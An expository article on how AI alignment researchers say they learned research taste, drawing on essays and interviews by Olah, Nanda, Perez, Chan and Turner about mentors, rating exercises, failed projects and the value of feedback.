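# How AI alignment researchers say they learned to choose research problems

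## What research taste is and who has described acquiring it

Research taste is the judgement a researcher uses to decide which problems, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists in many fields talk about it, and it matters a good deal in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because the field has few settled methods and it can take months to find out that a problem was a bad choice. Since 2021, alignment researchers have published essays, interviews and working journals about how to improve research taste, and some describe how they improved their own.

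### A narrow and a broad meaning

Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team at OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Anthropic, defines taste narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Olah thinks taste is hard to practise because the only real test of an idea is to carry it out. That often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year.

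Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses "taste" broadly, applying it to every decision in a project that has no obvious right answer. In *How I think about my research process*, Nanda (2025) divides research into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and compressing the findings into something other people can use. Taste in this sense is needed in all four. It includes guessing which odd result deserves another day of work, or whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations.

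What a claim about learning research taste means depends on which meaning of the term the author has in mind. Someone who designs several experiments a week finds out which designs were poor much sooner than someone who picks one problem a year finds out whether it was a poor choice. Nanda uses the broad meaning because his impression from experience is that good judgement is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one kind of decision tends to help with the others. A month of small experiments would then also be training for problem selection. If that impression is wrong, a researcher could become excellent at running projects that were never worth running. Most of the practical advice in this area probably depends more on judgement being a general skill than on any other assumption.

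Both meanings leave out technique. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Olah splits research ability into taste and technique, and illustrates technique with a chemist handling vials and pipettes. In machine learning, technique is less visible and includes training models, programming well and even being quick with a code editor. Olah defines taste slightly more widely in the interview than in the essay from the same year, since he includes choosing good ways to attack a problem as well as choosing the problem.

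The two are hard to separate in practice. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, gives rough weights to what he looks for in collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, driving the direction of the project for 20%, and communication and teamwork for most of the rest. Only half of that 20% concerns the high-level question of what to work on. But the 70% includes choosing good next steps between meetings and predicting which fixes will work, and Nanda would call both of those taste. Perez also says that he often sets the direction himself when working with junior collaborators, so the weights partly reflect who does which job.

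Small differences in this kind of judgement compound. Suppose a proof takes four steps, and the mathematician has to pick the right move at each one. Someone who picks correctly 80% of the time has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of getting through in one attempt, and needs about 2.4 attempts on average. Someone who picks correctly 60% of the time has a 0.6⁴, or about 13%, chance and needs nearly eight attempts. Over ten steps, the chances fall to 11% and 0.6%.

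The model is crude. It treats the steps as independent and ignores the possibility of noticing a mistake halfway and backing up, which mathematicians do all the time. It also covers only moves within a problem already chosen, and a 41% success rate has very little value if the theorem was not worth proving.

### How soon a bad choice shows

Most of the accounts come from three areas of alignment research, which differ in how quickly researchers can learn that they chose the wrong problem.

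Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, whose inner workings no human designed by hand. Many experiments take minutes or hours, so researchers can usually recognise a poor one the same day, but recognising a poor research direction takes far longer. For a while, the field's biggest bet was sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate and ideally meaningful components. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, summarising an interview with Nanda, notes that they have not lived up to initial expectations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda describes moving a whole team away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and towards tasks whose results the team can check on today's models.

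Oversight researchers study how people can judge and correct AI systems whose work is hard to check. Their experiments can also be fast. Perez advises keeping frequent ones under about 16 hours, so that a run finishes overnight and the next one is ready by evening. It is much harder to learn whether a method will work on the systems it is meant for. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still finds it unclear whether debate and similar proposals work on research tasks that people struggle to supervise, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank the main oversight methods for AI agents in real use.

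Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research into what goals, agents and optimisation are. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair writes that the field studies powerful agents, which do not exist yet, and so sees no useful experiment to run on them. Researchers may find a flaw in a proof within an afternoon, but they may not learn whether the theorem was about the right thing until such agents exist. One commenter on the essay objected that humans and current AI models are both available as test cases, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be reliable about anything stronger. If the commenter is right, theorists could be getting more feedback than they do.

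In all three areas, then, researchers get quick feedback on experiments and arguments but slow feedback on their choice of problems. Asking colleagues is faster, but colleagues disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model, and estimated how often two researchers would agree on which of two proposals was better. Before any discussion the figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% once researchers had talked in pairs and the team kept only preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as a misread proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work at all. Even when researchers agree, they may share a mistake.

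### Who wrote, and in what form

LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the alignment field publishes, has a *Research Taste* page that links to thirty posts dated between March 2021 and July 2026. The page gives a fair idea of what these accounts are like, though some of the posts are not relevant (one is about nuclear espionage) and it doesn't include Olah's essay and interview.

Most of what established researchers have written is either advice or a description of how they work now. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, describes how he alternates between proposing an alignment method and inventing a plausible story about how it fails. He works largely on oversight, though with theoretical methods. Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022) breaks a similar process into smaller steps. Lawrence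 Chan's post of January 2023 urges machine-learning researchers to "touch reality as soon as possible". Perez's tips followed in 2024 and Nanda's series in 2025.

Interviews tend to yield more of a researcher's history because the interviewer asks for it. In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Henry Sleight asked Perez which early lessons about choosing projects had later turned out to be wrong, and Perez described changing his mind more than once about how much prior work to read. A month later, Chi Nguyen published an interview with Caspar Oesterheld as a case study in conceptual research. The 80,000 Hours interview with Olah covers his life from leaving university onwards, including an abandoned project on 3D printing.

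Fewer records date from before the outcome was known. Thomas Kwa published a research journal with Adrià Garriga-Alonso in November 2023. *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) contains notes by a software engineer who moved to full-time alignment research on 1 January 2026 and is learning the work of John Wentworth, an agent-foundations researcher. She reports that a few hours of Wentworth's explanations give her about a week of material to think through. *How (not) to choose a research project* (2022), by Garrett, Chu and Johannes, is also close to a journal. The three were trainees under Wentworth in the SERI MATS mentoring programme. They spent their first week choosing a project and wrote their review after three weeks.

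Researchers with long track records mostly write advice, while those who describe their own learning as it happens are mostly beginners, who cannot yet know whether their taste is any good.

### Reading a history out of advice

Much of the material is advice, so a reader has to infer the author's own history from it, and the inference is often wrong. Olah dropped out of university and never took a degree, but he tells almost everyone who emails him about it that they should go to university. Perez often starts from whatever seems to be working and looks for the larger purpose during or after the experiments, but he warns junior researchers that relying on this approach alone will probably serve them less well unless a mentor can vouch for the direction. Both sensibly adjust their advice for the differences between themselves and their readers, so their recommendations don't describe what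 they did themselves.

Christiano hardly discusses learning in his essay. The most autobiographical passage is a reply to an objection, where he says that the problem looked much harder to him ten years earlier, lists the ideas that made it look easier, and calls much of the progress "a personal journey of rediscovering things that other people already knew". He gives the order in which the ideas arrived but doesn't credit a teacher, a book or a failed project, so the essay doesn't establish whether he learned to choose problems on his own.

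The accounts are also not independent of one another. Xu says that most of his essay came out of extensive conversations with Christiano, so where they agree, they are closer to one source than two. Small points of wording deserve little weight in at least one account, Nanda's, because he wrote it with the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he thanks as a co-author and which worked from his old posts and a long voice memo.

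It helps to distinguish three claims an author might make: that something formed their own judgement, that it helped people they mentored, and that readers should do it. Olah makes all three within a page. He thinks his taste has improved and that doing some things like his exercises helped. He thinks the exercises also helped the occasional person he mentored or managed. He offers them for readers to try, but adds that he is hardly an expert.

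Accounts of how people acquire research taste rest on different kinds of evidence. A researcher's account of their own judgement depends on memory, and on knowing how that judgement would have developed otherwise. A mentor describing trainees has watched several people from the outside, though they might have improved anyway. Perez's estimate that most people can reach a good or great level on his criteria in 6 to 18 months is a mentor's account. A recommendation may not be based on either sort of experience. Olah's exercises follow fairly directly from his diagnosis that feedback is scarce, and would be reasonable to suggest even if he had never tried them. A recommendation alone is therefore weak evidence about how anybody learned.

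Perez says that he was actively bad at some of his own criteria about six months into doing research, and that he improved a lot with practice. His account is believable, but his example is implementation speed, which is a matter of technique, so it doesn't show that practice builds taste.

Researchers credit or blame four influences for their taste: mentors, their own projects (including the failures), reading, and earlier training in a field such as physics, mathematics or machine learning. These are hard to separate in any one person's life. Olah moved into machine learning partly because Michael Nielsen, whom he knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series to practise the material. Nielsen then treated him more or less as a graduate student for six months or a year, while Olah also did his own research.

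## Learning taste from a mentor

Olah says the months under Nielsen helped him "mature a ton as a researcher". He was about 20 and held a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant that let people under 20 spend two years on their own projects. He had spent roughly its first year on 3D printers. Nielsen's seminar came just after the image-recognition results of 2012, when neural networks were about to become popular. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he then had some "very modestly interesting" results and began visiting research groups to give talks on them. He spent about a week writing one email to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, who accepted him as a PhD student. Olah went to Google instead, for an internship that lasted two years.

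Olah's story is good evidence that an apprenticeship can turn someone without a degree into a working researcher, but weaker evidence that Nielsen taught him to choose problems. Olah describes the effect of the apprenticeship but not how Nielsen taught. He also traces his main research question, what is going on inside neural networks, to his own fascination with the fact that these systems did things no human knew how to program.

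At a dinner in 2012 or 2013, Olah pitched his 3D-printing plans to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky said that the project didn't seem valuable but looked like a great way to develop skills. Olah was annoyed at the time and thinks it took him a few years to agree completely, as he now does. He also had other reasons for changing fields, such as the departure of his main collaborator. The episode suggests that researchers can benefit from asking experienced outsiders about their choice of problem, but may take years to accept the answer.

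### Scores out of ten

For other people, Olah recommends something that takes much less time than six months of supervision. The first exercise in *Research Taste Exercises* is to write down a list of research ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The researcher reconsiders the ratings that seem wrong, then discusses any remaining disagreements with the mentor. In the interview, Olah calls this probably the most useful of his exercises and adds that a researcher who still disagrees might do the experiment. When a researcher can run only a few experiments, contested ideas are good ones to test because the result checks both people's judgement.

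Mentors may also be more honest when scoring a list of ideas than in conversation, because giving one idea out of twenty a low score is easier than telling someone that the one plan they care about is bad. Olah says he struggles to give negative feedback and has to push himself to do it with people he manages. Wiblin, his interviewer, became more cautious after telling a handful of people that their plans were terrible and getting a mixed reception.

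The score loses information. A safe, dull idea and a wild one that would matter enormously if it worked might both get a 4, for opposite reasons. A trainee who sees only the 4 could conclude that the mentor dislikes ambition. The discussion therefore matters, and a mentor short of time should probably rate fewer ideas and explain more of the ratings.

### Mentors as labelled data

Olah later mentored others himself, including Nanda. Nanda wrote *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) while working under Olah at Anthropic. In it, he says that ready access to Olah's advice and intuitions had made him a far more effective interpretability researcher. One of his top priorities was to absorb as many of Olah's conceptual frameworks as he could.

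Nanda compares learning from a mentor to supervised learning, the standard way of training a neural network on labelled examples. The network predicts a label for an input, such as a photograph, and is adjusted slightly if the prediction differs from the correct label. Here the trainee is the network, a research decision is the photograph, and the mentor's answer is the correct label. Doing research alone is closer to reinforcement learning, where a system tries things and gets a reward, often long afterwards, with no indication of which of its many decisions led to it.

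To compare their judgment with the mentor's, the trainee writes down the questions they plan to ask before a meeting, along with the answer they expect to each and the mentor's likely reasons. If the mentor will be rating ideas, the trainee rates them privately first. Without a written guess, the trainee can easily hear a sensible answer and believe they would have said the same.

Nanda recommends that the trainee then ask the reason for any question or suggestion from the mentor that they didn't expect. Suppose a trainee studying why a language model refuses harmless requests expects the mentor to suggest collecting ten thousand examples, but the mentor suggests reading fifty refusals first. The trainee asks why and learns that the refusals may have several unrelated causes, which would make an average over ten thousand of them hard to interpret. The trainee can use that reason in other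 projects, where the advice to read fifty refusals wouldn't apply.

Finally, the trainee restates the reasoning in their own words and asks what is wrong or missing. Nanda is very fond of this step. It is easier for a mentor to correct a summary than to teach from scratch, and trying to summarise an argument shows the trainee which parts they don't understand or are taking on trust.

Trainees won't learn much from some disagreements over scores. Of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, 17% came from one person's misreading and 9% from ignorance of relevant earlier work. A trainee who changes their mind whenever two scores differ would therefore sometimes be learning from a misreading. The 23% that came from different empirical expectations are probably the most useful for learning taste.

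### Ninety minutes a week

Nanda has since become a mentor himself. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says he takes on about eight trainees every six months or so through MATS, the mentoring programme formerly called SERI MATS. They work in pairs, with one project per pair, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often doesn't read their code. Trainees get quick feedback on code and soon become good at it without him. He contributes prioritisation and research taste, which take him little time to apply and which the trainees would struggle to replace.

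This is the best argument for mentors in any of these accounts, because it explains why even brief contact with one could matter so much. Only a few decisions in a project may determine whether months of work are worthwhile, and a mentor can help with them in minutes. The argument also implies that mentors matter most where other feedback is slowest, such as in choosing a research agenda, where even a fairly unreliable adviser could help.

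Wiblin says that Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years and that around seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies. But Nanda tries to select people who can already work fairly independently, so some of them would have done well anyway. Also, if Nanda steers a pair of trainees away from a bad project, they write a better paper whether or not they could have spotted the problem themselves. Their paper is evidence that they benefited from his taste, but evidence that trainees have acquired taste of their own would have to come from the projects they choose after the mentor has gone.

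The enthusiasm also comes from a small group. Nielsen taught Olah, Olah taught Nanda, and Nanda's recommended exercises draw on Olah's. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently. The same applies to Xu's agreement with Christiano, who influenced Xu.

### How much faster is a mentor?

Researchers can get feedback on their ideas much faster from a mentor than from experiments. A large machine-learning experiment might take a month, or 720 hours, to set up and run, and it shows how one idea turned out. A mentor can give feedback on ten ideas in an hour of conversation, which is about 7,000 times as fast.

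The figure treats a mentor's opinion as if it were as good as an experimental result. To correct for this, suppose that an idea is equally likely to be good or bad, that a finished project gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and that a mentor gives the right verdict 60% of the time. These accuracies are illustrative. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message reduces uncertainty, measures the value of each verdict in bits, where one bit fully settles a question with two equally likely answers. A verdict that is right with probability p carries

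1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

For the project this is 0.531 bits, and for the mentor it is 0.029. Each project therefore carries about 18 times as much information as each rating, and the mentor's advantage falls from about 7,000 to about 400. The result depends heavily on the mentor's accuracy:

| How often the mentor is right | Bits per rating | Ratings worth one project | Speed advantage |
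| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.119 | 4.5 | about 1,600 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 18 | about 400 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 73 | about 100 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | none |

The bottom half of the table is realistic. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts on language software to predict which of two ideas would perform better. Majority votes of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, and the best expert on each topic, identified afterwards, was right 60.0% of the time.

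Even 400 overstates the advantage, because the 720 hours include nights and weekends, while the hour with the mentor is a working hour. If a month has 160 working hours, the advantage at 60% accuracy drops to about 90. More importantly, mentors have limited time. One of Nanda's pairs sees him for about six and a half hours a month. If they spent all of it on ratings, they would get through 65 ideas, which would give them as much information as three or four finished projects. That is still a very good use of the time, especially since the trainees can run their own project as well.

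Availability should therefore count for a lot in choosing a mentor. On the same assumptions, a rating from someone who is right 65% of the time is worth about 2.3 ratings from someone who is right 60% of the time. A star supervisor who is right 65% of the time would therefore teach a student less than the weaker mentor would if the star had only a third as much time for the student. Nanda reaches a similar conclusion from experience. He says that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy or because skill at research doesn't make someone a patient teacher. He suggests approaching more junior people, such as someone who joined his team in the last six months.

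The calculation's weakest assumption is that each rating's errors are independent of the others. A mentor who undervalues theoretical work will make the same mistake in the hundredth rating as in the first, and a trainee who studies the ratings carefully will learn it. Someone who learned to predict this mentor perfectly would be right only 60% of the time, however many ideas they discussed. Neural networks have the same problem when one careless person labels all the training data.

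Having more mentors helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Five people who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would be right 68% of the time by majority vote. But researchers in the same group have often read the same papers and talked to each other for years, so a second opinion from a rival school of thought is probably more useful than a fifth from the same group. Olah warns that collaborators and advisors are likely to strongly influence a researcher's taste, and suggests looking for neighbouring schools with very different taste and stating the best version of their view.

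### When mentors mislead

Some researchers think they did better by ignoring their mentors. Olah's essay includes a reply from Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, who said that most of the errors in his research came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work started with ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Szegedy thinks a research idea has to be either ahead of the others or contrary to conventional wisdom, and that the second takes less skill but more courage. Sergey Gorbunov, a cryptographer, told junior researchers not to listen to advisors at all. He argued that graduate school is the only place where people can fail as often as they need to, and that established researchers have their own agendas. He conceded that this advice could also be a reason to ignore it.

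Olah replied to Szegedy that there was a lot of truth in this. His own career supports it. He says he often tries to work on things the research community undervalues, and he describes understanding neural networks as a big bet that most other people weren't making. A mentor who shared the field's average opinion might have given that bet a low score.

But he also warned about survivorship bias. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 ideas are important, and that mentors dismiss 60% of the important ideas and 90% of the rest. Most researchers who succeed with an important idea will remember their mentors dismissing it, because mentors dismissed 12 of the 20. But mentors also dismissed 882 unimportant ideas, so a dismissed idea has only a 1.3% chance of being important. Of the 106 ideas they endorsed, 8 were important, which is 7.5%. In this example, a student would do better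 by starting with the ideas that mentors liked, even if Szegedy's memory is accurate.

Memory makes the bias worse. A researcher who drops a good idea on a mentor's advice may see someone else publish it two years later and regret it, but one who drops a bad idea usually hears no more about it and never finds out how many months the mentor saved them.

Olah also replies that scientific maturity matters. He suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, while others would thrive. Differences in maturity probably explain most of the disagreement. Deferring to a mentor who is right 60% of the time helps a student whose guesses are no better than chance, but hurts a researcher who is right 70% of the time. Szegedy and Olah could therefore both be right about different people, or about the same person ten years apart. But researchers don't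 know how often they are right, and a beginner can easily believe they are right more often than their mentor.

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Alex Turner describes what can happen when someone keeps deferring to others. He felt insecure about his credentials when he began working on alignment. As far as he remembers, he decided to become respected first, because other people's feedback was initially a better guide than his own taste. The plan was reasonable, but being respected became his main aim. He worried about upvotes, winning arguments, and someone tearing a post apart because he had left a gap in it. When a comment by a high-status person confused him, he skipped the confusing part because he assumed he was misreading it.

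Turner gives a small example of recovering from this. He read that, according to Pavlov, dogs don't need to learn to salivate at the sight of food. This seemed wrong to him, since the dog's genes would have to encode how to recognise food. After about eight minutes of searching, he found Pavlov's lectures, which describe puppies that a colleague had raised on milk alone. When the colleague showed them bread or meat, they produced no saliva. Turner thinks he would previously have suppressed his doubt.

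Wanting to avoid criticism also distorts researchers' choice of problems. In 2022 Quintin Pope brought Turner a new approach to alignment. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to a solution, and decided to publicise it even though he expected to look a little silly. He would previously have worked out the remaining parts first, so that nobody could criticise him. A 5% chance of solving alignment could justify a lot of work, but a researcher who mainly wants to avoid embarrassment would reject the idea because it is probably wrong.

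The pressure Turner describes came mostly from an audience, including strangers who might comment on his posts, and he doesn't name a mentor who gave him bad advice. He also regrets ignoring some good advice. In 2019 Daniel Filan, then at UC Berkeley, suggested he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready, told himself he should read more papers first, and kept proving theorems about familiar problems. He now calls this a rationalisation and thinks he should have moved on from those problems much earlier. He gave too little weight to a specific suggestion that made him uncomfortable, even as he deferred too much to people's status. He had only begun to fix most of these habits a few months before writing, which is too soon to know whether thinking for himself has led him to choose better problems.

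Olah describes a failure in which PhD students try to bend their own interests into something their advisor will accept. The resulting ideas are compromises, and the student loses the chance to build taste. This can happen even when the people around a student officially support whatever they want to do, because it is hard to keep going when nobody else is enthusiastic. Trying to please the advisor would also spoil the rating exercise, because a student who lists only ideas the advisor will like gets high scores and learns nothing about the ideas left off the list.

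Olah suggests that a student whose interests differ from their group's can either move somewhere that fits them better or temporarily adopt the group's interests and try to show good taste within those. He generally favours moving, once the student has thought hard about what they want and found something that excites them. Turner moved after starting his PhD in computational chemistry. He decided that he would rather be expelled than miss an internship at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, and found a new advisor who would let him work on AI safety.

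### Deferring and disagreeing at the same time

Nanda's 2022 post partly describes the damage done by the opposite advice. When he entered the field, people told him to form an "inside view", meaning a set of beliefs he could argue for from basic premises without relying on anyone's authority. He took this to mean he had to work out for himself, before graduating, whether AI safety mattered and which research direction was best. Experienced researchers disagreed about both, so the task seemed impossible, and the stress almost made him give up on the field.

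Nanda got out of this by trying things. He did three internships in a row, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at DeepMind and at CHAI, and asked the researchers he met how their work was supposed to help. One researcher at OpenAI told him that he too had started without clear views and formed them gradually by working. Nanda then joined Olah's team without being sure it was the best option. A few months later he was clearly glad he had joined, though there were still big gaps in his understanding where he was confused or deferring to others.

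Nanda concludes that deferring and thinking for oneself are two ends of a spectrum, and that people start near the deferring end. A beginner might work on AI safety because clever people say it matters. Later they might be able to give a five-step argument but understand only two of the steps and take the other three on trust. They progress by recognizing which steps they take on trust and gradually replacing that trust with their own understanding. The paraphrasing step in his routine helps trainees identify those steps.

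Nanda also keeps two separate beliefs about the same question, one based on his own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account. He expects the second to be more accurate and uses it for big decisions, but he continues to develop the first. Keeping them separate also helps other people avoid counting the same opinion more than once. If Alice thinks a problem matters, Nanda works on it because of Alice, and Bob sees two people who seem to agree, then Bob will be more confident than he should be. Charlie then sees what seem to be three independent opinions, though all of them came from Alice. This could easily happen to a research agenda in a field as small and closely connected as alignment.

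The same habit makes the rating exercise safer. For each idea, a trainee can write down their own rating and the one they expect from the mentor. If their predictions of the mentor's ratings get more accurate over time, the trainee is learning the mentor's taste. If their own ratings move towards those predictions without any argument or result to justify the change, the trainee is probably just deferring more. When the two ratings stay apart, the trainee can raise the disagreement in the next meeting or test it.

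Nanda says that realising he was allowed to disagree with impressive people was a big step. He recommends questioning anything an expert says that might be wrong. He expects that roughly 90% of the time the expert will be right and the questioner will learn something, and that the other 10% of the time the expert will have missed something. He would also decide whom to trust on each subject by asking whether the person would find out if they were wrong. He would trust a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics, but not about the best way to teach it, because the professor has probably never tested the alternatives.

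By that test, alignment mentors' judgment is more reliable for some choices than for others. An interpretability researcher who has seen thousands of experiments succeed or fail deserves a lot of trust about which one to run next. But at three projects a year for ten years, the same researcher has only about thirty results to learn from when judging whole projects, and perhaps none when judging research agendas. Nanda similarly distinguishes having the intuitions to do good research within an agenda from knowing whether the agenda is ultimately useful. Mentors can probably teach the first quite well, but their advice on the second deserves less weight.

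Even so, it can make sense for a beginner to adopt a mentor's agenda wholesale. Nanda imagines ten good researchers with different beliefs, only one of whom is right. A newcomer who can't tell which one should give each a 10% chance. Picking one agenda at random and committing to it gives the newcomer a 10% chance of doing useful work. Splitting their time equally among all ten would almost certainly produce none, because they would never understand any agenda well enough to contribute. But nine times out of ten, a newcomer who commits to one agenda also absorbs the taste of someone who is wrong, so they need to be able to leave.

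Nanda also doubts that close supervision is always best. He has no PhD and is sceptical of them in general, but he says the field needs more people who can set new research agendas. He thinks a PhD is often a better place to learn this than a company, because nobody can really stop a student from doing what they want. Some of the people he respects who recommend a PhD told him that being left on their own for a while was one of the best ways to learn it.

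## Learning taste from one's own projects and failures

A student working alone on a project still gets feedback from whether the experiments work. The best argument for learning taste this way is that a result can show that the mentor, the student and most of the field were wrong. A failed project also gives more detailed feedback than a mentor's score out of ten. A researcher who spends three weeks on an idea that doesn't work has often seen which assumption was wrong, and can check whether the next idea relies on it too.

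In Nanda's experience, people become confident in their ideas long before the ideas are good. He often mentors people who are too attached to a flawed idea and don't engage well with criticism, and he finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps them a lot. He still doesn't tell beginners to hold back until their confidence is justified, because confidence gets people through the messy part of a project. An overconfident beginner therefore finishes more research and collects more evidence, which will often correct the overconfidence if they pay attention to it.

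Learning from a project takes some record-keeping, since it is easy to falsely remember having had doubts all along. Nanda recommends keeping a research log and, before the work starts, writing down a prediction and the reason the idea seems good. Afterwards, the researcher asks what was surprising, what they would do differently, and whether the outcome came down to luck, execution or judgement. The written reason matters as much as the prediction, because if an experiment works for a different reason, the researcher was lucky but without the record would probably credit their taste.

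### Three projects that came to nothing

In his post about touching reality, Chan argues for getting this feedback early. He defines touching reality as running an experiment, or proving a new and non-trivial theorem, that could show a belief to be wrong. Writing code or inventing a formalism doesn't count by itself. Chan argues that newcomers probably have bad ideas because they don't yet know the field's main results. Published claims are also often misleading, and published algorithms may depend on details the papers leave out. A concrete result also makes it harder for a colleague to approve of an idea they have misunderstood.

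Chan illustrates this with his own failed projects. In late 2016 and early 2017 he spent a month on neural networks with a tree-shaped structure, on the theory that language is tree-shaped. He struggled with an early version of the programming library TensorFlow and spent most of the month cleaning up code. The theory turned out to be wrong. He thinks a few toy tasks would have shown him this much sooner. He also thinks he would have treated his difficulties as evidence against the idea if it hadn't felt like the only one he would ever have.

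He then joined a project at CHAI that used Bayesian neural networks, which keep track of their own uncertainty, to decide what to ask people about their values. Impressive papers by well-known professors made this look straightforward, but several months of work produced nothing. A few months later, a research engineer found that many of these algorithms, including the one Chan's project used, often failed on toy problems with four dimensions. Nobody seems to have written up that check, and Chan doubts he could find the code, so the diagnosis rests on his memory. (Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who commented on a draft of the post, had himself spent years in Bayesian machine learning.)

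A conference rejected the paper from another project explicitly because it lacked a study with human subjects. Chan didn't want to run one and eventually dropped the project. This was during the pandemic, when he was feeling gloomy in general.

These failures had different causes, though to an outsider they would look much the same because each took a lot of time and led to no result. The first idea was wrong, the second project relied on a tool that didn't work, and the third stopped because of an experiment Chan never ran. Only the tree-shaped networks were clearly a poor choice of idea. Chan could learn from the second project to test tools before relying on them, but only because someone else happened to investigate.

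Scott Emmons objected in the comments that improvements on toy examples often disappear on realistic ones, and advised spending almost no time on toy experiments for new deep learning methods. Chan added a note agreeing that toy results aren't enough. Both positions make sense if toy tests are mainly for ruling out algorithms, since one that fails in four dimensions is unlikely to work in a million.

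In *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, Lawrence Chan says much of his advice is aimed at his past self and he wouldn't take it too seriously. In December 2024 he added that he would no longer actively recommend the post, partly because the field had moved towards experiments. His advice is therefore good evidence of what he learned from his mistakes, but it may be wrong for someone who already runs experiments all day and rarely stops to think.

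### How much one failure can teach

A simple calculation shows how much the confusion between causes matters. Suppose half of a beginner's ideas are good. A bad idea produces a convincing result 5% of the time, by luck. A good idea does so 40% of the time, because beginners often botch the execution. These numbers are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

| | Good ideas that work | Chance the idea was good, after a failure | Chance the idea was good, after a success | Bits per project |
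| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 40% | 39% | 89% | 0.14 |
| Skilled researcher | 80% | 17% | 94% | 0.48 |

The beginner started at 50%, so a failure should barely change their view of the idea. The skilled researcher learns much more from a failure. The earlier comparison between mentors and projects used 0.53 bits for every project, which was too high for beginners. For this beginner, the mentor's speed advantage would be nearly four times as large as in that comparison.

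Technique therefore helps people learn taste, though it isn't part of taste. This is a good reason to follow Nanda's advice to master coding, running experiments and analysing data first, and to expect the choice of problems to improve later. A beginner can also learn more from a failure by ruling out some of its causes. For example, if the same code works on a problem with a known answer, poor execution is a less likely explanation.

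The calculation also suggests that beginners learn more from their successes than from their failures, contrary to what people usually say. Failure may instead help by motivating them or by getting them to leave a bad field sooner. Unlike a single researcher's story, studies of early-career setbacks can test this on many people.

A software engineer who moved into alignment wrote an account of 2023 that shows how hard it is to identify the causes of one's own failures. The engineer wanted to get into SERI MATS, so they applied to a wide range of mentors instead of choosing a subfield. Once there, they spent much of their time improving their mathematics, which was their weak point. They then switched to interpretability and entered a two-week research sprint, where their teammate did most of the work. When the two separated halfway through, the engineer did not know what to do and gave up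 after a couple of days. By then they had already accepted funding for six months of interpretability research.

They spent part of that time on engineering tasks for a more experienced researcher, which went better, and then took a job testing AI models for the UK government. The engineer concludes that they weren't suited to interpretability and should have built on their strengths. They have decent evidence for this, since they found the daily work drudgery and couldn't think what to do after the first obvious experiment or two, and had neither problem when testing models. But they also say they might have done okay with enough mentorship and time.

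The engineer learned mostly about fit, and that a project can suit one person badly and still be worth someone else's time. They had left model testing because they couldn't see how it would help, and they returned after the release of GPT-4, when governments began to take such tests seriously. Leaving looks like a poor decision in hindsight, though some research into what was happening then might have changed it. The engineer still endorses the reasoning behind the move to interpretability, given what they knew, even though it didn't go well. This account separates the quality of a decision from its outcome more clearly than most of the others do.

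### Misleading success

Researchers can also make progress on a problem without noticing that they chose it poorly. Olah began his work on 3D printers, the subject of his dinner with Karnofsky, by designing the printers. He then joined a friend in a startup that made open-source software for designing objects to print. He told 80,000 Hours that he had hoped to bring printers to everyone and perhaps end scarcity. A printer that could print most of its own parts would be cheap to copy, and people could then have anything it could make. He designed a printable vacuum cleaner and worked on printable microscopes.

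Olah now says this wasn't very useful. Enthusiasts could print perhaps 80% of a printer, but the remaining parts were the hard ones, so they seemed closer to the goal than they were. He also now thinks that a lack of open-source design software was never what held printers back. He doesn't remember Karnofsky's exact argument, so these reasons may partly be his own later thinking. The project also never clearly failed in a way that could have taught him the lesson at the time. His collaborator left, and neural networks seemed more exciting.

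Turner regrets staying so long on research problems that brought him academic success. He spent much of his PhD on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from having large unwanted effects, and on theorems about when AI systems tend to seek power. By the end he had two spotlight papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* he is proud of the work but says he should have stopped much earlier. He stayed because the problems had clear boundaries and it felt good to prove new theorems. He says his main impact measure is pointless for aligning very capable AI.

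Turner noticed the mistake after Pope's approach gave him something he found more promising, not because a theorem had failed. He then felt worse about the older approaches, though he had no specific new objection to them. He suspects he had been clinging to them, and that having another reason for hope made it emotionally safe to admit how little he expected from them. That seems plausible, but people also tend to undervalue old projects when excited about a new one, and his account was only a few months old.

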